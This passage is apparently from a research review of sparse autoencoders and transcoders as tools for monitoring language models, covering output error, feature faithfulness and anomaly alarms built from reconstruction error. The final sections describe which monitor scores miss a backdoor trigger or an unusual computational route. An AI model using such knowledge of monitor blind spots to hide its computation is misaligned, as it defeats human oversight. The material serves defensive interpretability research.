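where x₁ and x₂ are the coordinates of an activation. If an error changes this difference by d, the variance of the logit changes is 0.5 × 0.5 × d², so the KL divergence is about d²/8.

| Error | Squared length | Change in logit difference | New probabilities | KL divergence |
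|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 | 73% and 27% | about 0.12 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% and 47.5% | about 0.001 |

The smaller error has a hundredth of the squared length of the larger one but about a hundred times the KL divergence. A monitor that ranked these cases by reconstruction error would therefore reverse their order by output error.

Output error, like agreement on the top token, depends on how confident the model is. If the two probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the variance would be 0.99 × 0.01 × d², and an error of (0.1, 0) would produce a KL divergence of only about 0.005, even though the activation would change by just as much.

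The formula may not hold for errors as large as those of real sparse models. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, moved activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream increasingly far in chosen directions and recorded the average KL divergence. The divergence usually stayed almost flat at first and then rose roughly linearly, whereas the formula predicts that it rises ever more steeply.

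### Are autoencoder errors unusually harmful?

In early 2024 Wes Gurnee reported what looked like a serious defect in SAEs. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with SAE reconstructions, and separately with random points just as far from the true activations. The reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. This suggested that SAE errors were in especially damaging directions, and that reducing squared error might not make SAEs more faithful.

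The comparison was unfair because a random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions of the stream, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the output depended on only 77 of the dimensions, only about a tenth of a random error's squared length would be in dimensions that affect the output.

Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test with a baseline that allows for this. They took the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or samples from a distribution with the same covariance, and moved the original activation in that direction by the length of the SAE's error. The resulting KL divergence was generally close to the SAE's, and nearly the same at layer 6. An earlier baseline had moved the original activation towards another one, which did extra damage because it partly subtracted the original.

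Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, say these follow-ups show that the effect disappears. Lee and Heimersheim are a little more cautious, because the comparison still varied considerably between layers. Their result removes most of the reason to think that SAE errors are abnormal. It also confirms that the length of an error alone doesn't determine its effect, since the random errors and those in the fairer baseline had the same length but quite different effects.

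SAE errors are also far from random. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the activation could predict 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared error, and that large SAEs mostly had high error on the same contexts as small ones. They also split each error into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and a remainder. On average, both parts increased the cross-entropy loss in proportion to their size.

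### A power law and where it breaks

Gao and colleagues found a much tighter relationship when they compared whole autoencoders. They kept the number of active features fixed and varied only the total number of features. Each autoencoder's output error, measured as either KL divergence or the increase in cross-entropy, followed a power law in its average squared error. Under a power law, each halving of the squared error reduces the output error by the same factor, so one can choose between such autoencoders using squared error, which takes less compute to measure.

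The law doesn't hold for other comparisons. At the same squared error and with 128 active features, autoencoders that used TopK had a lower output error than those with other activation functions. The relationship also failed to hold when Gao and colleagues changed the number of active features after training. Allowing slightly more features than in training reduced the squared error, but allowing many more increased it substantially and affected the output much less. Presumably much of the extra error was in directions that had little effect on the output.

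The larger limitation for monitoring is that the power law relates the average errors of different autoencoders, not their errors on single inputs. For any one autoencoder, the inputs with the largest reconstruction errors may not have the largest output errors.

### Training on output error

If output error is what matters, one could train on it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, did this with SAEs. They insert the reconstruction into the frozen model, run the remaining layers, and minimise

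KL divergence between the two outputs + φ Σ fᵢ

where the second term is the usual sparsity penalty. The squared error at the SAE's own layer doesn't appear at all. They argue that squared error can waste an SAE's limited capacity on patterns that are common in the data but unimportant to the network's predictions.

They trained SAEs on GPT-2 small, each with 46,080 features. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 that disrupt the model's predictions by similar amounts.

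| Training objective | Average active features | Features in use | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output error | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output error and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAE trained on output error needed fewer than half as many active features for the same result. When Braun and colleagues compared SAEs with equal numbers of active features, training on output error cut the cross-entropy increase by more than 55%. Training on output error took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the ordinary SAEs more data or more features didn't noticeably reduce the difference.

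Training the SAE only on output error left activations at every later layer much further from their values in the original model than using the ordinary SAE did, although the final predictions were about equally good. Braun and colleagues infer that the altered activations take a different path through the network. For example, the SAE might use a transformation in a later layer that the original model uses for something else.

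To discourage this, they added the squared errors at all later layers to the training objective. This reduced those errors almost to the level of the ordinary SAE and kept most of the gain in sparsity. The error at layer 6 stayed higher, as expected, since the objective does not penalise it.

Lee and Heimersheim took the errors of SAEs trained on output error and scaled them to different lengths. The KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. Training had evidently moved the remaining errors into directions in which the model is insensitive to all but large changes. A monitor that relied on output error could miss a large internal discrepancy in one of these directions.

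Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that output error stops being a good measure of quality once it becomes the training target. They reply that a good explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for this directly. But this doesn't remove the problem of alternative paths, which they try to solve with additional loss terms.

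### A short fine-tune gets most of the benefit

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper method. Karvonen first trains the SAE on squared error as usual, then switches to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens, at most a tenth of a typical training run:

½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α × KL)

The squared error and the KL divergence can differ by a factor of 50 to 1,000. Karvonen therefore resets α for every batch to the ratio of the two, so they contribute equally.

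On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, this reduced the cross-entropy increase by 20% to 50%. In a comparison on Gemma with 500 million training tokens, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or outperformed SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout when they had 40, 80 or 160 active features. They took about half as long to train. With 20 active features they did worse, apparently because the fine-tuning had not converged.

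Much of the error that fine-tuning removes seems to have a simple structure. Karvonen got more than half the benefit using only rank-2 updates to the SAE's weights. Small corrections applied after the SAE gave about 60% of the benefit. Adding them to an already fine-tuned SAE helped very little, so the two methods seem to fix the same error.

Karvonen also tried fine-tuning on KL divergence alone. The model's loss on new text was virtually the same as with the combined objective, but the squared error was much worse. As Braun and colleagues also found, many different activations lead to nearly the same output, so output error can't be used to tell them apart.

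Better predictions didn't consistently make the features more useful. On benchmark tasks, fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at representing known concepts with single features, but worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier. The effects on TopK SAEs were smaller and mixed. SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout scored notably lower on several tasks, even though their cross-entropy was similar.

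Quirke and colleagues report that fine-tuning on KL divergence can also improve a transcoder's performance when it is inserted into a model, although similar tuning slightly worsened the attribution graphs for GPT-2.

### Errors accumulate across layers

Most of these results are for one sparse model inserted at one place in the network. A replacement model has a sparse model at every layer, so the errors can compound.

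In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) inserted public SAEs into several layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once. With SAEs at three layers, the model's cross-entropy loss was 3.55. With five it was almost 10, which is worse than predicting tokens from their overall frequency alone. A different set of seven layers gave 7.83, so the choice of layers matters as well as the number.

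Chen and colleagues then kept the SAEs fixed and fine-tuned the language model around them, using small additions to its weights. This lowered the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs, and from 3.55 to 2.45 with three. For single SAEs, mostly on Gemma 2 models, it removed 30% to 55% of the cross-entropy increase. The SAEs then describe the altered model, so the method would be acceptable for monitoring only if that model were also the one in use.

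Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The transcoders explained roughly 85% to 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs, averaged across layers. They could replace the MLPs in later layers with little loss of accuracy, or in all layers if they replaced only the outputs for the one token that summarises the image. But when they replaced the MLP outputs for every token, errors compounded with depth.

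An obvious remedy is to train the transcoders at all layers together on the final output, so that each learns from inputs that include earlier errors. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this.

### Three ways to run the same transcoders

Their model has four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders for its MLPs, keeping an average of 8, 16 or 32 features active per layer. All the training minimised the KL divergence at the output, with no term for matching any individual MLP. They used three protocols:

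- **Clean-input:** Transcoders replace all four MLPs, but each encoder reads the residual stream that the original model would have had at that point.
- **Error-propagating:** Transcoders replace all four MLPs, and each encoder reads the stream as altered by the earlier transcoders.
- **Single-layer:** A transcoder replaces one MLP, and the rest of the model stays as it was.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer transcoders under each of the three protocols and cross-layer transcoders under the first two, then tested every set under all three. If each transcoder accurately reproduced its own MLP, the protocol should make little difference.

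| Training | Test | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Single-layer | Single-layer | about 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Single-layer | All four inserted together | about 0.56 to 0.99 |

The best matched results, 0.18 and 0.32, are for per-layer transcoders, and even these errors are substantial. By the earlier comparison with training compute, an error of 0.32 makes the model about as good as one trained with 8% of the compute, and 0.18 corresponds to somewhere between 12% and 27%. The mismatched errors are much larger. An increase of 2.9 nats means that the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of 18 on a typical token. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

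### Do the layers compensate for each other?

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained with errors propagating learns both what its MLP does and how to correct the systematic errors of earlier transcoders. They call this a compensatory strategy and contrast it with a faithful copy of the original computation.

A one-dimensional example shows how this could happen. Suppose the residual stream starts at 1. The first MLP adds 1, and the second adds half of its input, so the stream goes from 1 to 2 to 3. Now replace the first MLP with a transcoder that adds only 0.6, so the stream reaches 1.6. A faithful copy of the second MLP would add 0.8 and finish at 2.4. Training on the final output would favour a second transcoder that multiplies its input by 0.875, because it would add 1.4 and finish at exactly 3. If this transcoder instead receives the clean input of 2 while the first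 transcoder's output stays in the stream, it adds 1.75, and the stream finishes at 3.35. If it is inserted alone after the real first MLP, the stream finishes at 3.75. Of these three setups, only the one used in training gives the correct output, and the second transcoder is a poor model of the MLP it replaces.

Compensation is also possible with clean inputs. Each transcoder's error depends on the input to its layer, so a later transcoder may be able to estimate an earlier one's error from the clean stream and add a correction.

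A simpler explanation for at least some of the damage is that neural networks often do badly on inputs unlike those they were trained on. A transcoder trained only on clean activations might therefore fail on altered ones even if it hasn't learned to compensate for anything.

The transcoders trained one layer at a time help distinguish between these explanations. They also learned only from clean inputs, but the loss increased by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four ran together, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 for transcoders trained jointly on clean inputs once errors could propagate. If the 0.56 to 0.99 increase was also measured with propagating errors, as Bushnaq and colleagues' explanation of it implies, then unfamiliar inputs alone can't easily account for the difference of about 2 nats or more, and something about joint training made the transcoders more fragile.

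The single-layer figures also help estimate how much the errors amplify one another. Four separate loss increases of 0.13 to 0.19 add up to between 0.52 and 0.76, while running all four transcoders together increases the loss by 0.56 to 0.99. If the low ends of these ranges belong to the same transcoders, and likewise the high ends, most of the combined increase is the sum of the four separate increases, and amplification adds perhaps 10% to 30% to that sum. Amplification could be a much larger problem in a network with dozens of layers.

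This is good evidence that joint training on output error produces transcoders that depend on one another, but weaker evidence that they do so by correcting one another's errors. With no penalty on errors inside the network, the four could also have learned to divide up the computation differently, without any of them correcting another's errors. The mismatch figures don't show which of these happened. To find out, one could give each transcoder the input it was trained on, compare its output with the real MLP's output on the same input, and check whether the differences cancel earlier errors.

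The experiment also tests an extreme objective, and doesn't cover the squared errors at later layers that Braun and colleagues added or Karvonen's mixture of squared error and KL divergence. Either might prevent much of the damage. The paper's purpose is to introduce a competing method, which breaks the network's own weight matrices into simple parts. That method was much more stable, with a loss increase of 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. But it did worse than the best transcoders under matched conditions. With 16 active features, transcoders trained and tested on clean inputs had a loss increase of about 0.23. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this difference as an expected consequence of decomposing the network faithfully.

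The clean-input results matter most for monitoring. A monitor that only reads features runs alongside the original network, which still uses its own MLPs, so every encoder receives clean activations. Transcoders trained with errors propagating would then receive inputs unlike their training data, however well they had performed as a replacement model. Joint training on clean inputs avoids this mismatch, but a low output error would still not show whether any one transcoder describes its own layer.

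## Whether the learned features match the network's own computation

A transcoder with low error, whether measured inside the network or at its output, may still compute its results differently from the network. A monitor that reads the transcoder's features would then track the transcoder's computation rather than the network's. Interpretability researchers call a replacement, such as a transcoder, mechanistically faithful if its parts correspond to steps in the network's own computation.

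Suppose an MLP layer computes ReLU(x₁) and ignores x₂, but x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout the training data. A transcoder that computes ReLU(x₂) has zero error on that data, and more data of the same kind won't reveal the difference. But on the input (3, 0), the layer gives 3 and the transcoder gives 0. If x₁ signalled some dangerous behaviour, the transcoder's feature would fail to detect it on this input. The reconstruction error would rise to 3, so an alarm based on error might still go off, but the features wouldn't show the cause.

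The two functions have the same outputs on the training data but different slopes. At (3, 3), a small change in x₁ affects only the layer's output, while a small change in x₂ affects only the transcoder's.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger transcoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. For example, it might replace a weapons feature with separate features for guns, knives and explosives. This can lower the error without activating more features per token, because each narrow feature fits its own cases more closely. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that in the extreme, a transcoder could have one feature for every training example, in which case it would have memorised the data without finding any general pattern.

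Absorption stops a broad feature from firing on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose the word "dog" should activate an "animal" feature with direction (1, 0) and a "dog" feature with direction (0, 1), both at strength 1. The L1 penalty is then 2λ. If the dog feature's direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), it can produce (1, 1) alone at a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore favours an "animal" feature that fires for cats and horses but not for dogs. Its strongest examples would all be animals, so its label would look right. A monitor that relied on a single weapons feature could miss any weapon that has its own narrower feature.

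Bushnaq and colleagues measured splitting by comparing per-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features, trained on the same four-layer language model. They counted two features as a match if their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In the smaller transcoders, 57% of features had more than one match in the larger ones. This measure is rough because two features can write in similar directions for different reasons. But the larger transcoders also used almost all their extra features, as one would expect if splitting were common.

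### Addition as a lookup table

Anthropic's researchers found a related problem in how transcoders represent addition. *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, reports that the transcoders learned a separate feature for each case. For example, one feature covers adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a last digit of 5.

Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. For example, a model could represent a number's last digit d as an angle of 36d degrees on a circle. To add 6 and 9, it would start at 216 degrees and turn another 324, ending at 540 degrees. This is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the angle for 5. The same rule works for all 100 pairs of digits, while a lookup table would need an entry for each pair.

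The table gives correct answers with only one active feature per sum, so a sparsity penalty favours it, but it hides the mechanism that the cases share. Lindsey and colleagues also argue that capturing everything a model computes this way would probably take an astronomical number of features.

Their alternative is a sparse mixture of linear transforms, which approximates an MLP layer as

ŷ = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

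The factor φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) determines whether transform t is active and how strongly, and UₜVₜ is a low-rank matrix that multiplies the input. A transcoder feature adds the same vector at varying strength, whereas the vector a transform adds depends on the input. In the circle example, a transform that is active when the second number ends in 9 could turn the first digit's angle by 324 degrees. Ten such transforms would replace 100 lookup features.

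Lindsey and colleagues trained mixtures and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. At the same L0, even the smallest mixtures had lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The comparison somewhat favors the mixtures, because L0 counts a transform of rank 32 to 512 as one unit, the same as a feature that writes in a single direction.

They tested faithfulness on Anthropic's 18-layer research model by comparing how each replacement's output and the real layer's output respond to small changes in input. At the same L0, the mixtures matched the layer substantially better than the transcoders did. Part of this gap comes from the rank limit on transcoders without skip connections. Larger transcoders also seemed to match the layer less well, although they usually have lower reconstruction error, so lower error is not a reliable sign of a more faithful transcoder.

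The mixtures are harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues could tell when a transform is active (one fires on Spanish text, for example) about as easily as they could for a transcoder feature, but they often couldn't tell what it does. Some transforms seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that carries influence from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. A transform also has no fixed output direction, so a monitor would need SAEs before and after the layer to describe what passes through it. Lindsey and colleagues present the method as preliminary.

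### Agreement between training runs

If a transcoder finds features that the network itself uses, two training runs that differ only in their random seed should find similar features. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by training each type of transcoder with five seeds. They matched each feature from one run with the feature from another run that had the highest cosine similarity, then averaged these similarities.

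| Training objective | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error at each layer | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Output error | 0.44 | 0.35 |

Transcoders trained on output error therefore depend much more on the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues trained the per-layer transcoders in this test one layer at a time, so the low score can't come from layers compensating for each other, as they may have in the three-protocol experiment. A more likely reason is that output error doesn't fully determine the features.

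Every run could learn the same shortcut, so even perfect agreement between runs wouldn't prove that the features are faithful. Lookup tables for addition may be such a shortcut. Runs could also disagree without all being wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

Some disagreement between training runs may come from stopping training too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction error levelled off within 20 passes through the data, but agreement between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and ended at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random vectors. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* also found that reconstruction can look finished while the similarity between runs is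 within 1.5% of chance. Longer training made the decoder vectors more similar, but agreement on the features' activations lagged behind. A monitor depends mainly on when features fire, so similar decoder vectors are not enough. Both experiments used SAEs, and transcoders might need more or less training.

### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues' own method, adversarial parameter decomposition, expresses each of the network's weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces, uvᵀ, instead of building a replacement with a different form. Each piece reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. For each token, a second network estimates which pieces are needed to produce the model's output. Training then removes the other pieces, wholly or partly and in many combinations, and penalises any change in that output.

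The combinations matter because two pieces might cancel. If one adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the logit by 3, so the method must count both as needed. The same rule makes lookup tables fail, because a piece that exists only to reproduce one training example would disrupt the output on other examples whenever training left it in place.

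On the four-layer model, the method used about 10,000 pieces, and the average token needed 205 of them. Making eight times as many pieces available hardly changed the number it used, which is good evidence that it doesn't split features the way transcoders do. Over the same range, only 2.7% of pieces had more than one match, compared with 57% of transcoder features. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because a piece with no match also counts as unsplit. Even between runs with different seeds, the average best similarity was only about 0.5, close to the threshold for a match.

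The method's main weakness is that removing certain combinations of the pieces it marks as unneeded can evidently change the model's output a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to remove these pieces. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, by which point the output no longer resembled the original.

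Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because a search can also exploit random interference from parts that barely contribute. But they think their method could be much more robust than it is. They have applied it only to small models, so it isn't yet an alternative for monitoring a deployed model.

### Sanity checks against known and random features

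Researchers can't check a real network's features against a list of the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some were common and others extremely rare. The researchers then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity.

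All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Given the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% of features produce more than half of all activity, so an SAE can explain most of the variance without finding the rare ones. This is a problem for monitoring, because the behaviours that most need to be detected may well be rare in the training data.

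The artificial features were independent, unlike those in real networks, and there were 32 of them for every dimension. Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. But in an easier version where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them while BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200. So results can depend heavily on the activation function, even though TopK and JumpReLU transcoders performed about equally well on GPT-2.

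In a second test, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with some of the SAEs' vectors fixed at random values or kept close to them. One version froze the decoder vectors, another froze the encoder vectors, and a third let the decoder vectors move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
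|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability score (BatchTopK) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Causal editing score (BatchTopK) | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The editing test copies feature strengths from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A successful edit changes the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random starting values did as well on this test as the fully trained one, and its features were almost as easy for a language model to describe.

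However, that SAE was not very random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a vector to turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction originally at a right angle to it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream have a similarity close to zero. The SAEs with fully frozen parts did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current benchmarks, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing, and the results support only the criticism.

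Chanin reaches a similar conclusion about SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of its metrics failed several reliability checks, and the others were noisier than researchers had assumed. One of the two failing metrics measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading correlation from a classifier. Karvonen's fine-tuned ReLU SAEs did worse on a task of this kind, so that result deserves less weight.

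Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders or crosscoders, and don't claim the same gaps would appear there. The problem probably carries over, because researchers train transcoders with the same kinds of sparsity constraint and judge them by similar interpretability scores. If a half-random SAE can score almost as well as a trained one, transcoders' higher scores don't show that their features are closer to the network's own. But a transcoder has to predict an output it doesn't receive, which might leave less room for arbitrary solutions. In the *Sparse Transformer* experiment, where the true vectors were known, transcoders came closer to them than SAEs did. The frozen baselines would be a simple way to check this on ordinary networks.

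### Are neurons readable already?

Studying the network's own neurons avoids part of this problem, because the network computes with them. People can still describe a neuron wrongly, but the neuron itself is not an artifact of a second model.

Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable as they are. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In Cammarata's view, many neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts because they spread from one concept to neighbouring ones during training. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what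 counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

Shone and Dunlap examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the answer "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output would keep roughly the same meaning in most other layers. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder features, by contrast, drifted substantially in direction from layer to layer.

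Readable neurons would be of limited use if a model needed too many of them to process each token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. With their descriptions of neurons, another model was 95% accurate at telling passages on which a neuron fires from random text.

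That sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need if loss may rise by the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, or roughly 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. Gemma Scope 2 offers transcoders for that model with targets of 10 or 100 active features per layer, though they may well raise the loss by more than 2.9%. A person or program reading neurons would therefore have far more to track than one reading transcoder features, even if each neuron were easy to interpret on its own.

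Other researchers doubt that the neuron results show as much as Cammarata suggests. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to a newsroomamerica.com article (2026) on the debate. In early work on monitoring, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, picked out neurons that detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

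### Evidence from interventions

The best evidence that many learned features reflect something real is that changing them often has the effect expected from their labels. This happened in Ameisen and colleagues' acronym experiment and in Lin and colleagues' test of a pawn feature in a chess network. Parameter decomposition has produced similar results. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed two pieces that seemed to handle closing angle brackets, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead.

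The acronym and chess examples are more demanding tests than the editing benchmark on which half-random SAEs did well. In that benchmark, an optimiser chooses which features to swap, so it can find a combination that works even if no single feature means much. In the examples, the researchers chose a few features because of what they appeared to represent, and the network responded as those interpretations predicted. But these are selected cases, so they don't show what fraction of all features would pass.

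Interventions also mostly test what a feature adds to the output, while a monitor relies on when the feature fires. In the example at the start of this section, raising the strength of the feature that reads x₂ would raise the output as predicted, even though the real layer never uses x₂. To catch the mistake, an experimenter would have to change x₁ and x₂ separately and check whether the feature and the layer respond to the same changes.

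## Flagging unusual inputs by reconstruction error

A transcoder's errors can serve as a warning signal even if nobody can interpret its features. A transcoder trained on ordinary text learns to reproduce what an MLP layer does with that text. If the layer then does something rare or absent in the training data, the transcoder will probably reproduce it badly, so an unusually large error suggests unusual computation. This method can miss abnormal computations that the transcoder reproduces well and flag harmless ones that it reproduces badly.

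### From errors to an alarm

Building such a monitor takes five steps:

1. Train a transcoder for each layer on ordinary text, or take a public one.
2. Run the original model on trusted inputs and record the normalised squared error at every layer and token.
3. Compute the mean μₗ and standard deviation σₗ of these errors for each layer. Convert every new error e into z = (e − μₗ)/σₗ, which puts all layers on the same scale.
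4. Combine an input's z-scores across tokens and layers into one number.
5. Choose a threshold from the scores of trusted inputs that played no part in step 3.

The fourth step requires choosing between the average and the maximum z-score over tokens. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token prompt has a z-score of 8 and the rest average zero. The average is 0.008, too small for any threshold to detect, while the maximum is 8. But the maximum rises with length even on ordinary inputs. If the z-scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the largest would average about 1.5 for 10 tokens and 3.2 for 1,000, so a monitor that uses the maximum needs different thresholds for short and long inputs.

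Errors at neighbouring layers may also rise and fall together, which the Mahalanobis distance takes into account. If two layers' errors have a correlation of 0.9, an input with z-scores of 2 and 2 has a distance of 2.1, while one with z-scores of 2 and −2 has a distance of 8.9, because the two errors rarely move in opposite directions. The distance also increases when errors are unusually low, whereas averaging the errors would make such an input look more normal.

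Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, follow almost the same steps with a signal that needs no transcoder. They record how the residual stream changes from one layer to the next, and measure how far each change lies from its average on 200 clean examples. They convert each layer's result into a z-score and combine the layers with a Mahalanobis distance. The threshold is the score that 10% of the clean examples exceed. When they score a clean example, they leave it out of the reference data so that it doesn't influence the norm it is compared with.

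Even so, the false positive rate in their backdoor tests averaged 12.5% to 15.7%, depending on the model, instead of the intended 10%. They attribute this to the small number of clean examples. A stricter threshold needs many more clean examples, since a set of 200 will usually contain none from the most extreme 0.1%.

### Four errors to choose from

The same procedure works with at least four kinds of error. The simplest is the error at each layer when every transcoder reads the original model's activations. A monitor could instead run the replacement model alongside the original and measure the accumulated error, which is the distance between their residual streams. From the same run, it could compute the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. It could also build a local replacement model for the input and measure what share of the influence on the output passes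 through error nodes.

| Score | Earliest time available | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Error at each layer | When that layer has run | All the transcoders |
| Accumulated error | When that layer has run in both models | All the transcoders and a second run of attention |
| KL divergence | After the last layer, before the model picks a token | The same, plus a second set of logits |
| Share through error nodes | After choosing an output token to explain | All the transcoders and at least one backward pass |

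All of these scores take a lot of compute with large transcoders. For Qwen3-4B, the encoders in the public set with 163,840 features per layer need about 15 billion multiplications per token, nearly four times as many as the language model. Transcoders with 16,384 features per layer would need a tenth of that. The second and third scores also require memory for a second set of attention keys and values. A full attribution graph takes minutes, but a rough version of the fourth score needs only one backward pass from the chosen logit. This pass gives a slope g for each MLP output, so g · ε estimates the contribution of the error ε to the logit, and g · ŷ estimates the contribution of the reconstruction ŷ.

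### Three inputs, four scores

A toy model with two MLP layers shows how the scores can disagree. Its residual stream starts at (0, 0), and the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 10x₁ + 0.1x₂. On ordinary inputs, the first layer adds nothing. The second adds 0.2 to x₁ unless x₁ is already at least 0.2, so the model outputs "yes" with a probability of 88%. The transcoders reproduce this behaviour exactly but have no features for anything else.

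Three unusual inputs affect the model in different ways. A harmless new topic makes the first layer add (0, 3), which hardly affects the answer. A backdoor trigger makes it add (−0.4, 0), which lowers the probability of "yes" to 12%. In the third input, the user hints at the answer, which makes the first layer add (0.2, 0). As a result, the second layer adds nothing, and the probability of "yes" stays at its usual 88%.

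| Input | Squared error at the first layer | Accumulated squared error at the end | KL divergence | Share through errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topic | 9 | 9 | 0.004 | 13% |
| Trigger | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Unusual route | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The error at each layer is by far the largest for the harmless topic. Accumulated error does no better here, although it could in a deeper network whose later layers amplify the trigger's effect. KL divergence flags the trigger, because the replacement model lacks the backdoor and gives the ordinary answer. But it misses the third input, because the replacement model doesn't respond to the hint. Its second layer produces the answer in the usual way, so the two models' outputs match. Only the share through errors shows that the original model's answer came from something the transcoders don't capture.

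Real transcoders make errors on every input, which blurs these differences. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model predicted a different top token from the original model on half of their test prompts, so a trigger would have to stand out against an already high baseline of KL divergence. KL divergence also depends on the text the model has already written. Once "I HATE" is in the context, both models will probably predict "YOU", so the divergence may be large only on the first word or two of a hostile reply.

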